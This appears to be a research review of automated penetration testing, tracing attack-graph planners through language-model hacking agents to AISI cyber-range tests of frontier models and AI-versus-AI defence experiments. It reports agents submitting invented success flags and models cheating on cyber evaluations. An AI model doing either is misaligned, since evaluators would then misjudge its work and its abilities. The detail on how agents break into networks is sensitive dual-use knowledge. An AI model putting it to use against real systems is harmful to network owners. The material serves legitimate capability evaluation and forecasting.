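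Hand-written attack knowledge and incomplete network knowledge are stronger explanations for why the tools changed security practice so little. Together they made MulVAL's predictions unreliable, and the reliance on hand-written attack knowledge also led CALDERA's developers to give up goal-directed planning. BloodHound largely avoided both problems. A lack of validation made both problems worse, because researchers who never compared their predictions with real attacks were unlikely to notice how poor their inputs were.

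The fixed set of actions mattered most for tools meant to replace human testers, who can improvise. Transfer from simulation was decisive for reinforcement learning but irrelevant to the other methods. Leaving out defenders barely limited tools that produced repair lists, because an administrator can close a route without knowing whether anyone would have noticed an intruder using it.

This ranking is based on a handful of tools, most of which are known because they succeeded. Other tools with easily collected data may have disappeared without leaving a record, as Heat-ray nearly did.

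### Too little ability, or too little demand?

Perhaps the technology was good enough and too few people wanted it. Heat-ray is the best evidence for this, because it worked on a very large organisation and Microsoft still abandoned it. Network Computing described the market for automated pentesting as limited. Happe and Cito's interviewees disliked "all-in-one" tools and preferred to combine several small ones.

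But when these testers explained their dislike, several complained about the tools' ability, saying that a fully automated tool "cannot replace a pen-tester". They also mentioned setup time and gaps in each tool's coverage. Their answers suggest that they did not want the tools available to them, but not that they would have rejected one that worked.

Organisations had good reason to automate attack planning. Happe and Cito describe a chronic shortage of testers, and *AEGIS* reports that experts needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths for a three-day exercise in Singapore in 2025.

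The tools' lack of ability therefore seems a better explanation than weak demand for why none replaced human testers. Demand helps explain which partial solutions survived and why companies invested little in more realistic ones. Unreliable tools also attracted few buyers, and the small market gave developers less money to improve them.

Some reasons for slow adoption apply only to authorised testing. A criminal does not need the owner's permission, may not care about crashing a machine, and has no use for a repair list. Slow adoption by security teams is therefore weak evidence that attackers would be equally slow to use a tool that worked.

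## Did the first language model agents fail for the same reasons?

The first language model agents got past some of the old obstacles but had trouble with others. They could work without a description of every attack step and start without a map of the network. But they forgot what they had found, repeated actions that had already failed, and sometimes reported successes that had not happened. In 2025 researchers got much better results by giving agents ready-made actions or a separate planner. By early 2026, though, plain agents were beating most of the specialised systems, so later models may need less of this help.

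These results come from models released between 2023 and early 2026, and newer models are much stronger. The results still help distinguish failures caused by the task from failures caused by the models of the time.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A language model has learned about software and its weaknesses from text, so it can try an attack step that nobody listed. It can also read the results. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attack agents, describes inputs that include scan results, system logs, source code, forum posts and screenshots. Older planners needed a person or a purpose-built program to turn such material into facts they could use.

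General knowledge was often not enough to complete an attack. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source attack systems and two plain coding agents on 22 web security tasks, running each task twice. All 15 used the same model, DeepSeek v3.2, in the main comparison. On a task involving a published vulnerability in a common web server, the agents identified the right vulnerability in 25 of the 30 runs but completed the attack in only 8.

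One system, CTFSOLVER, succeeded both times because its developers had given it a tested example for that vulnerability. When Peng and colleagues removed its library of such examples, it failed both times. Hand-written attack knowledge could therefore still help, but it could also lower performance. When the researchers removed the knowledge libraries from six systems, four scored higher. The largest rise was from 42 to 57 out of 130. That system's library contained sample passwords, and the agent had relied on them too heavily instead of trying others. Some of the smaller changes may be chance, since each system attempted each task only twice.

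A planner could not fill in a missing attack step. Missing steps also put these agents at a disadvantage, but they could sometimes overcome it, and a badly chosen list of steps could be worse for them than no list.

### Forty networks and a command line

Early agents did best against single machines. Xu and colleagues report that RapidPen gained control of a machine in 60 per cent of runs, at 30 to 60 cents per run. PentestGPT, another early system, suggested commands for a person to enter.

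*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, first released in January 2025) tested whether such agents could cross a whole network. The revised version uses 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The researchers modelled some of them on reports of real intrusions, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and generated 30 layouts with a program. The agent had to steal particular files or take full control of particular machines, which took between 5 and 104 tasks depending on the network.

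The researchers first tried existing systems on ten of the networks, and almost all of them failed. PentestGPT suggested at most six commands before stopping. CALDERA, which has a library of more than 1,000 actions, also failed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 performed best, with direct access to a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. On the full set of 40 networks, it reached at least one target in only three.

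To find out why, Singer and colleagues drew an attack graph for each network, showing how a competent attacker could get through it. The graph was made up of states, such as having found a weakness or gained access to a server. A task was a series of commands that moved the attacker from one state to the next. They then checked in the agents' logs whether each task belonged to a successful attack and, if so, whether the agent had carried it out correctly.

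Between 47 and 90 per cent of the command-line agent's actions were irrelevant, depending on the model and the network. It also carried out 6 to 41 per cent of its tasks incorrectly. When it did break into a machine, its methods of keeping control were often unreliable, which made the next step harder. Its record of the attack filled up with unhelpful detail. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations.

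The share of irrelevant tasks makes the agent look worse than it was, because the researchers judged relevance knowing the solution, while the agent had to discover the network as it went. A good human tester would also have pursued some irrelevant tasks. But the execution errors were plain failures, which older planners had mostly avoided by using commands that people had already written and tested.

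### Five actions instead of unlimited commands

Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, which lets the model choose among five broad actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Ordinary code written by the researchers translates each action into computer commands and carries it out.

With the same model, Incalmo reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks. This measure was generous because it required only one success in five attempts. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts in 28 networks and captured every target in only nine networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

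Incalmo also keeps a record of what the attacker has learned and can calculate possible routes from it. This is an attack graph again, but Incalmo updates it during the attack and does not need a complete description of the network at the start. To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested ten models on ten networks:

- With Incalmo intact, each model succeeded in six to nine of the networks.
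- Without access to the record and the attack graph, models succeeded in one to five fewer.
- Without the five broad actions, when models had to choose from 19 smaller ones, none of them succeeded in any network.

The broad actions therefore made the biggest difference. The language model still decided what to do and in what order, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models of that period were bad at carrying out attacks than that they could not plan them. In a further test on three networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all five kinds of action itself, with a limit of ten exchanges for each, and it failed every time. But Incalmo also made planning easier, because a model choosing among five options has fewer unproductive actions to choose from.

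Incalmo got these results by relying on hand-written attack knowledge and a fixed set of actions, which were both obstacles in earlier planning research. It used only known vulnerabilities, and the same team built both the actions and the test networks, so the results do not show how often the actions would be insufficient in a network that someone else designed. The test networks also had no defenders.

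In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the attacker needed to scan from inside as well as outside. The model did not seem to account for the fact that a scan can give different results from different places. In the toy network, the equivalent mistake would be to scan from outside, miss inner, and never scan again from middle. In other runs, the model stopped after capturing one target, although it could have used Incalmo to find routes to more.

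Anthropic describes another agent with some predefined tools, built by the US laboratory PNNL to recreate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimated that the agent reduced the work from several weeks to three hours. That estimate compares the agent with people, so it doesn't measure how much the tools contributed.

### Adding a classical planner

The December 2025 paper *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* went further and gave part of the planning to a separate program. Its system, CheckMate, keeps a list of facts about the target and a list of actions with preconditions. Unlike an ordinary classical planner, it can leave an action's outcome unknown until the language model has carried out the action, read the result and added new facts to the list. The planner then works out which actions are possible next.

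This resembles how CALDERA alternated between planning and acting, but a language model does the reading that CALDERA's developers had to program. The planner also does less than the name suggests. If the known facts allow a complete route to the goal, the system follows it. Otherwise, the planner lists the available actions and the language model picks one.

CheckMate's developers tested it on 120 deliberately vulnerable applications and compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the model Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code had no special preparation for attacks, but it had already done much better than four specialised systems, which rarely ran a successful exploit. CheckMate did better still, gaining working access to the target in 88 per cent of its attempts. The developers report that it improved on Claude Code's success rates by more than 20 per cent.

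On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 and took an average of 7.75 minutes, which were 53 and 54 per cent less than Claude Code. CheckMate also succeeded in all three runs of each task, while Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of the tasks.

The developers attributed three faults to the language model agents. Claude Code did not keep to a plan and would drop a promising approach halfway through to try something unrelated. It skipped steps in long chains of reasoning and missed small clues that an experienced tester would recognise. It also tended to write its own scripts when better specialist tools were available. In one example, Claude Code needed 26 steps for an attack that CheckMate completed in three. Part of that difference comes from how steps were counted, because one of CheckMate's steps combined a full scan, several further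 checks and a search for matching vulnerabilities.

CheckMate's advantage came from both planning and a large collection of predefined actions for specialist tools, which directly addressed one of the three faults. In a separate test on 20 tasks, the developers gave Claude Code either a searchable library of those tools or a structured planning file that it had to keep up to date. Both versions also broke in, though more slowly and at greater cost than CheckMate. In that test, the planner improved speed, cost and consistency more than it extended what the agent could do. Each target was a single application, so the study hardly tested lateral movement, where a plan might matter most.

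### Forgetting, repeating and giving up

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed runs from five systems. They attributed 42 per cent of the failures to missing tools, incorrect commands and similar gaps, and the other 58 per cent to poor planning or lost information by agents that had already shown they could use their tools. The proportions varied with the length of the attack. On web tasks of one to three steps, better tools would have fixed 68 per cent of failures. On a network of five hosts, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79 per cent of failures would have remained even with better tools.

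The most common planning failure was forgetting, at 18 per cent of all failures. Agents would find a password early in an attack and no longer have it when they needed it. Classical planners had almost the opposite problem, since they had trouble discarding outdated facts. Reinforcement learning agents without a memory are more like the language model agents in this respect.

Letting a language model keep notes did not necessarily help. Peng and colleagues found that one system wrote notes frequently but read them back in only two of its runs, and in one of those the notes misled it. Another system kept only its ten most recent messages when its record became too long, and then repeated earlier work.

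Older systems repeated actions too, but usually because a model or simulator wrongly treated each retry as a fresh chance. Language model agents repeated themselves because information got lost inside the system. In one system that Peng and colleagues tested, the part that carried out tasks passed too little information to the planning part about why a task had failed, so the planning part proposed almost the same task again. This system used 801 tool calls in its only success on a hard task.

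Deciding when to abandon a path is difficult for any attacker. A POMDP planner could calculate when another attempt was no longer worthwhile, if someone supplied the right probabilities. Language model agents made no such calculation. On one test machine, PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to recover a password and never considered the other way in. It took an average of 12.4 steps down a path before changing course. Deng and colleagues built a new version that estimates how difficult each path is, which changed course after an average of 5.1 steps.

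The new version also had trouble judging when to give up. It abandoned the right path after three failed tries at an undocumented communication protocol. It could not distinguish a hopeless approach from an unfamiliar one. Some agents also stopped much too early. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 sometimes quit after about 20 of the 100 rounds allowed.

In a small pilot test, a language model's estimates of how many steps remained were off by 4.2 on average, but it ranked paths from shortest to longest fairly well. Metric-FF also relied on rough estimates of this kind, but it could check each action against an exact model.

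### Successes that never happened

Invented results were a new kind of failure. In the tasks Peng and colleagues used, an agent proves its success by finding a hidden string of text called a flag. Some agents submitted incorrect flags and stopped. On one task, three systems decoded an unrelated string on the website's home page and took it for the flag. In another case, an agent had almost completed a difficult attack when it mistook its own test text for the flag.

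The researchers write that eight of the 13 systems produced false flags, but their table lists only six, with 28 cases between them. Some of these cases occurred because the surrounding software accepted any text in the right format, even when the model had not presented it as the answer. False flags still occurred after the researchers switched to the stronger models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

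Older tools also reached false conclusions, but researchers could trace MulVAL's missed attacks to its data and rules, which they could then correct. A language model can introduce a false fact at any point in an attack. Adding a planner does not fully solve this, because in a system like CheckMate the planner depends on the language model to read the results. If the model misreads a result, the planner will reason correctly from a false fact, much as MulVAL did.

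### Do agents need a separate planner?

Deng and colleagues make the strongest case for explicit planning. They started with GPT-5.2 and plain access to a command line, then added parts one at a time:

| System | Web tasks solved | Hosts taken, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 2 |
| With planning based on difficulty | 77% | 3 |
| With a separate memory | 85% | 4 |

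Better tools made no difference on the five-host network, while planning and memory each added one host to the total. This fits the finding that longer attacks fail mainly because of poor planning, though one extra host is a small gain. On the web tasks, the full system beat the best older system by 24 to 31 percentage points with each of three models, whether or not the model did extended reasoning before answering. The older systems kept their original tools, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better tools from that of planning.

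The same experiment is also evidence against many earlier designs. With only a command line, GPT-5.2 solved 54 per cent of the web tasks. Four older systems, all with some kind of planning structure, solved between 50 and 61 per cent with the same model, so their structures added little or nothing.

Peng and colleagues found much the same. Their two plain coding agents, with short instructions and a few general tools, scored 72 and 69 out of 130. Both beat nine of the 13 specialised systems. Two of the specialised systems extended these same coding agents, and the additional work raised one score by only five points and lowered the other by one.

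Some evidence suggests that structure helps less as models improve. Deng and colleagues tested five older systems with GPT-4o and then with the newer GPT-5. On the web tasks, the gap between the best and worst systems fell from 12 percentage points to 9. They describe this as a fall of about half because they measured the gap relative to the lowest score, which had risen. On a set of 13 machines, they report that the gap narrowed from two machines to one, but this leaves out a system specialised for Active Directory. That system stayed at four machines while the best system rose from six to eight, so with it included the gap grew from two machines to four.

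A task that required combining several vulnerabilities gives clearer evidence. Agents using DeepSeek v3.2 completed it in only 5 of 30 runs. Peng and colleagues credit two of these successes to systems that kept an explicit record of their discoveries, and the agents did use those records, according to the logs. But each of these systems succeeded in one of two runs, as did each of the plain coding agents. Three simpler systems without such a record failed in all their runs. When the researchers ran these three systems with Claude Opus 4.6 instead, all of them completed the task reliably.

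However, stronger models did not always reduce the difference between systems. Peng and colleagues tried five models in both CTFSOLVER, which sends several agents to explore different possibilities at once, and XBow-Competition, a simpler system based on a coding agent.

| Model | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER | CTFSOLVER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77 | 88 | 11 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, reasoning version | 68 | 91 | 23 |
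| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 | 7 |

The lead was small with the strongest model, but it did not shrink steadily as scores rose. With Gemini, the simpler system scored higher, partly because CTFSOLVER's limit on rounds stopped some attacks that were close to succeeding. GPT-5.2 did badly in XBow-Competition because that system ends the task after any round without tool use. Whether a structure helps can therefore depend on the model.

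Deng and colleagues argue that better models will still need planning that takes difficulty into account, because the structure of the task requires it. Long attacks do require any attacker to remember discoveries and choose between paths, but that does not mean a separate program has to do this, since human testers manage without one. Deng and colleagues are also not entirely consistent, since they treat limited memory capacity as a temporary weakness of models but the loss of information during long attacks as a lasting one.

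The evidence up to early 2026 supports a weaker claim, that good tools and some kind of reliable record helped the models of that period, and that planning help mattered more as attacks became longer. Many of the particular structures that researchers built were of little use once a better model was available. A proper test of whether agents need a planner would run several generations of models on the same large network, with and without a planner but with the same tools. None of these studies did that. Singer and colleagues used large networks, but their newest model was Claude Sonnet 4. The comparisons that included stronger models used single applications, individual machines or a network of five hosts.

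## Which obstacles have the newest agents overcome in test networks?

By December 2026, language model agents could break into an unfamiliar test network without a map, a list of attack steps or a fixed set of actions. Earlier tools had needed at least one of these, and usually all three. The agents also did not attempt an exhaustive search, so they avoided the computation it requires. But no security team was defending the networks, and it is still unclear how well success in a test network predicts success against a real company.

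Most of the evidence comes from AISI, which tested successive models on increasingly difficult cyber ranges during 2026.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network. The agent starts with access to the network, explores it and tries to take complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the 32-step attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. These figures imply that its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, a little over half of the attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps across its attempts.

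The model was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit. AISI expected better results with a higher limit, so some of the failures may be due to the limit rather than a lack of ability.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, one more than Digital Watch had reported. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement in Mythos Preview precisely. If its earlier and later versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about one time in four.

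Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The later version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial controls.

A small improvement in skill can double the number of attacks an agent completes. In a 32-step attack that ends at the first failure, an agent that succeeds at 96.3 per cent of steps will finish 30 per cent of its attempts, while one that succeeds at 98.4 per cent will finish 60 per cent. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of Mythos Preview's reliability.

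Linking the steps also seems to have been harder than carrying out long tasks separately. In AISI's narrow tests, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, using no more than 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI estimated that each would take an expert at least eight hours. Yet the later version failed 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones with 40 times as many tokens, although that attack was also longer.

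The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were small, undefended networks, and AISI had left a weak route for agents to find. An agent might have found that route by recognising familiar weaknesses, so the results are only moderate evidence that agents can manage without the known attack steps that earlier planners relied on.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, which develops BloodHound, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Its protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that could block some attacks automatically.

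AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately leave a way in because they wanted to find out whether a model could discover and use one itself. The agent began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the company. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agent received no guidance beyond this goal.

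AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of its median time and cost.

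Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result. The result is still much stronger evidence of reliability than 6 successes in 10 on an easier network. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, though it cannot say by how much.

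Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, saying that the institute had expected the range it built to last a lot longer. Some news coverage contrasted the five months of building with the five-hour attack, but Thesis9 points out that this compares making a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would have needed.

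### A head start and missing protections

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off. These safeguards are the training and filters that normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore measure what the models can do, not what the public could get the released versions to do. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards after AISI tested a pre-release version.

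The network was also less secure than its design suggests. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026, so they were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to incidents.

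Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI said is unusual today. It had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network has fewer ways in but gives an attacker less to navigate.

AISI had also misconfigured the range, so the models could reach protected internal services directly instead of having to take over another machine first. In the toy network, this would be like letting outside connect to inner. The attacker could skip middle, but would still have to find inner and work out how to take control of it.

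GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the mistake did not make the network easy for every model. AISI said Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The mistake may still have removed part of the lateral movement that Zero Energy was supposed to test. AISI said the models effectively started like attackers who already had a foothold inside the network.

Agents in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also started with access to the network, so none of these results shows that an agent can break into a company from outside. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from agents that start with a foothold inside it.

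Some limits of the tests may have made the agents look weaker than they are. The agents had no internet access, and AISI thought that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Hand-written attack knowledge

The Astra models solved Zero Energy without a hand-written list of attack steps, so this obstacle looks largely overcome in test networks.

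Results on The Last Ones had suggested the same thing, but the route through it was planted, so agents may only have had to recognise weaknesses they had read about. Recognising a weakness was not enough in the tests by Peng and colleagues, where agents using an older model usually identified the right vulnerability but failed to exploit it. On Zero Energy, the Astra models had to both find a way in and exploit it.

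AISI's results cannot show whether people supplied attack knowledge during training, for example by preparing practice attacks for the models. If they did, the knowledge was general enough to work on a network that OpenAI had not designed, whereas earlier planners needed a matching action for every step.

Outside help may also still matter for weaker models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. If the scaffold worked by supplying attack knowledge, people were still writing useful knowledge for agents as of September 2026. If it mainly helped the models keep track of what they had found, the result is evidence about memory and planning instead.

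The conclusion about hand-written knowledge could change if AISI filled a range with in-house software that had no public documentation. If the Astra models failed there, then succeeded after someone gave them a written description of the possible attack steps, that would mean they had been relying on public knowledge about common products, and that someone would still have to write down what they need to know about other software.

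### A fixed set of actions

The evidence is stronger that the newest agents have overcome the limits of a fixed set of actions. Zorz quotes AISI's finding that the Astra models designed experiments and "built or repaired their own tools", which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. An agent that can build a tool during an attack is no longer limited to the actions its developers thought of.

This ability is also part of Critical, the highest level of cyber risk that OpenAI defines for its models. OpenAI says a model can reach this level by carrying out a new kind of attack against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level.

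This verdict would be weaker if outside experts read the logs and concluded that the models had only combined well-known techniques, because AISI would then have overestimated how original the attacks were. It would also be weaker if an agent restricted to a fixed menu of actions solved Zero Energy as often as the Astra models did. Those models would still have acted more freely than older systems, but the test would no longer show that they needed that freedom to succeed.

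### Incomplete network knowledge

Early language model agents often lost track of what they had found in a network. The Astra models began without a map or login details and still reached the goal in every completed run, so they must have explored well enough for this network.

AISI's mistake makes this conclusion less certain than the one about actions. The models could reach internal services from the start, so they could learn about those services earlier than an outsider normally could. They may not have needed to discover the network in stages, taking over one machine to find out what lay behind it. The Last Ones tested a longer sequence of this kind, but even the later version of Mythos Preview failed in 4 of 10 attempts.

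The network was also tidier than most. A real company may have forgotten machines, duplicate accounts and several generations of software, which give an intruder more to discover and more irrelevant information to set aside. In the tests by Singer and colleagues, the command-line agent already spent much of its effort on irrelevant tasks, so real clutter might slow an agent considerably, even if it also creates more ways in.

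The next version of Zero Energy could provide a direct test. If the Astra models still succeed from a foothold but rarely from outside, the misconfiguration was important in helping them break in. If they succeed from both starting points, incomplete knowledge will seem much less likely to be a lasting obstacle. Testing whether they can explore a typical company network would still require a larger and messier range.

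### Searching without a full graph

Early attack graph programs had to represent every combination of machines that an attacker might control. The Astra models could instead follow promising ideas and stop when one succeeded, so they avoided this search problem without solving it.

Twelve successful attacks show that Zero Energy could be compromised, but without an exhaustive search they don't show how many attack routes it contained. That number matters much more to defenders than to attackers, who need only one route.

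Searching this way still costs money, though the expense comes from tokens rather than graph nodes. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy. That is affordable for a small network, but these results don't show how the cost grows with network size. A network 100 times as large would cost about $16,800 to attack if the cost grew in proportion to the number of machines, or about $1.68 million if it grew with the square of that number.

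A real attack on a large company might be cheaper than either figure, because the agent could ignore most of the machines once it found a suitable route. Evaluators could test this by giving the same model a series of networks that differ mainly in size. The cost of searching would again be an obstacle if the number of tokens needed for each success rose much faster than the number of machines. The only clear trend so far is between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 60 per cent less per success than GPT-6 Astra on the same network.

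### Transfer to an unfamiliar network

Unlike many reinforcement learning agents, the Astra models did not need to practise on a network before attacking it. They solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it, and every completed run succeeded. The range ran real Windows systems on virtual machines, so the models could not succeed by exploiting a simulator's simplified rules.

These results are good evidence that what the models learned in training can transfer to an unfamiliar test network. They are much weaker evidence that it can transfer to a company's network, because a successful attack may have depended on the test network's missing protections, outdated software or unintended access.

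The security company Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities. But the model had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened too, so the results of the two evaluations seem to conflict.

"Hardened" may mean different levels of security in the two evaluations. Both tested GPT-6 Astra, so the difference in results probably comes from the targets or the test conditions. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but AISI had turned some protections off. Without a common standard, a company can't use either result to judge whether its own network is hardened enough.

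AISI could make the comparison clearer by restoring the missing protections and correcting the set-up mistake. If the success rate then fell sharply, it would mean the agents' skills had transferred only to a weakened copy of a secure network. If it stayed high, the remaining doubts would mostly be about cloud services, users and scale. Authorised tests at several real companies would be even better evidence, provided the evaluators also published the failures.

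### Fifteen hours with nobody watching

In April 2026, AISI said that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring, automated protection on individual machines and real-time responses to incidents. Zero Energy had the automated protection, and the Astra models overcame more defences there than earlier agents had faced. But it had no one to respond by disconnecting a machine they had taken, resetting a password or investigating a suspicious event.

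That leaves out much of what makes a long intrusion risky for the attacker. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and removing it for good, an attack lasting 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) would escape removal 11 per cent of the time. An attack lasting 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) would escape 45 per cent of the time, and the fastest run 76 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a faster attack could be more conspicuous. But the example shows that speed can help an attacker even if stealth does not improve. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on tests of evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent.

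Caution had little benefit in Zero Energy because no one was there to act on an alert. An agent might behave more quietly given evidence that defenders were watching. The success rate is therefore an unreliable guide to how the agents would perform on a defended network, but the lack of defenders does not show that they would fail on one.

Active defenders remain an untested obstacle until evaluators test agents on the same network with and without them. A small drop in success would suggest that defenders matter less than earlier researchers feared, while a large drop would mean that the perfect score depended on nobody intervening. A single exercise could not settle the question, because the result would also depend on how skilled the defenders were.

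### From a score to a prediction

Validation has improved in some ways since the days of attack graphs. AISI tested models it did not develop. The agents attacked real software, and AISI repeated the runs. Few earlier attack planning tools had been tested this way.

Forecasters want to know about real networks, but these results do not compare success in a test range with success against a company. The lack of validation is therefore still an obstacle.

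Narrow tests were a poor guide to results on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent on Irregular's narrow tests of network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Success rates on test networks could be just as misleading about real networks, either overstating or understating an agent's ability.

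Cheating is another problem. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test may not have the skill the test was meant to measure. Whether a model cheated is particularly hard to judge in Zero Energy, which had no intended route. The models' task was to look for mistakes in a network, so using the unintended access was not necessarily cheating, but it changed what the test measured.

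Evaluators can find some of these shortcuts by checking the logs, but they cannot learn from the logs how well a score predicts real attacks. To test that, they would have to use range results to predict which authorised attacks on real networks would succeed, record the predictions in advance and compare them with the outcomes. They would need to include both well-defended and weak networks, and both models that had failed in the ranges and models that had succeeded. If the predictions proved accurate, a result like GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would be much more useful to forecasters.

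## Which obstacles remain in real, defended networks?

Defenders who respond during an attack can often stop language model agents that easily beat undefended targets, at least in tests where the defenders are also AI agents. But some real organisations never notice an intruder, and many leave known weaknesses open, so an attacker may not face an active defender. Attacks are still hard to predict because real networks are large and cluttered and validation is lacking, but these obstacles give little protection to a company with an obvious way in.

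### Models with only one player

Most older models treated the network as fixed while the attacker worked. Hoffmann thought modeling the attacker's point of view was already very difficult, let alone modeling how an attacker and a defender might react to each other.

Suppose an attacker chooses among five actions at each of five steps, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible attacks. If a defender can respond in five ways after each step, there are 25⁵ possible sequences, or about 9.8 million. The modeller also has to estimate how likely each response is, which may depend on how many other alerts the staff are handling. Researchers had struggled to get reliable facts about machines and had even less information about the people defending them.

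A defender also breaks the assumption of monotonicity, because an attacker can lose access to a machine or the use of a password. Some planning researchers avoided this problem by giving the defender a single turn before the attack. The defender spent a fixed budget on repairs, and the attacker then looked for the best remaining attack. Such a model can help an administrator decide what to fix, but it doesn't include a defender who reacts to an intruder.

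Reinforcement learning researchers trained attackers and defenders against each other. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) reports that defenders trained this way in an extension of CyberBattleSim withstood sophisticated attackers better. But these agents learned in simulations of a few dozen machines at most, and their skills did not transfer to real systems.

### Agents against agents

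Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used language model agents as both attackers and defenders. An attacking agent first worked alone, then faced defending agents that closed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. They tried placing one defender at a critical point in the network, placing one on every machine, and giving a single defender full control of all the machines.

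| Test network | Taken with no defender | Taken with AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | All flags | None, with the best arrangement |
| 30 hosts | All flags | None, with the best arrangement |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 hosts | None |
| Company network | 11 of 13 hosts | 45 per cent fewer hosts, at a third of the speed |

These effects are large, but they combine two kinds of defence, closing weaknesses and detecting attacks. On the first two networks, where sessions lasted 60 minutes, defenders using Claude Opus 4.6 spent the first 4 to 15 minutes closing weaknesses. An attack could therefore fail undetected because its route no longer existed. Few real security teams could change every machine in a network that quickly, and real teams would also have to worry about disrupting other people's work.

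The defenders also made serious mistakes. On the company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But the smaller model failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender. In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55 per cent, but that range leaves out this failure. Most of them worked for two security companies, one of which supplied some of the test networks.

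A larger experiment, CyberArena, made every agent attack and defend at once. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) reports 466 matches among 12 combinations of model and scaffold. Each match had three 20-minute rounds. Agents could rewrite and restart their own services but lost points if those services stopped working properly.

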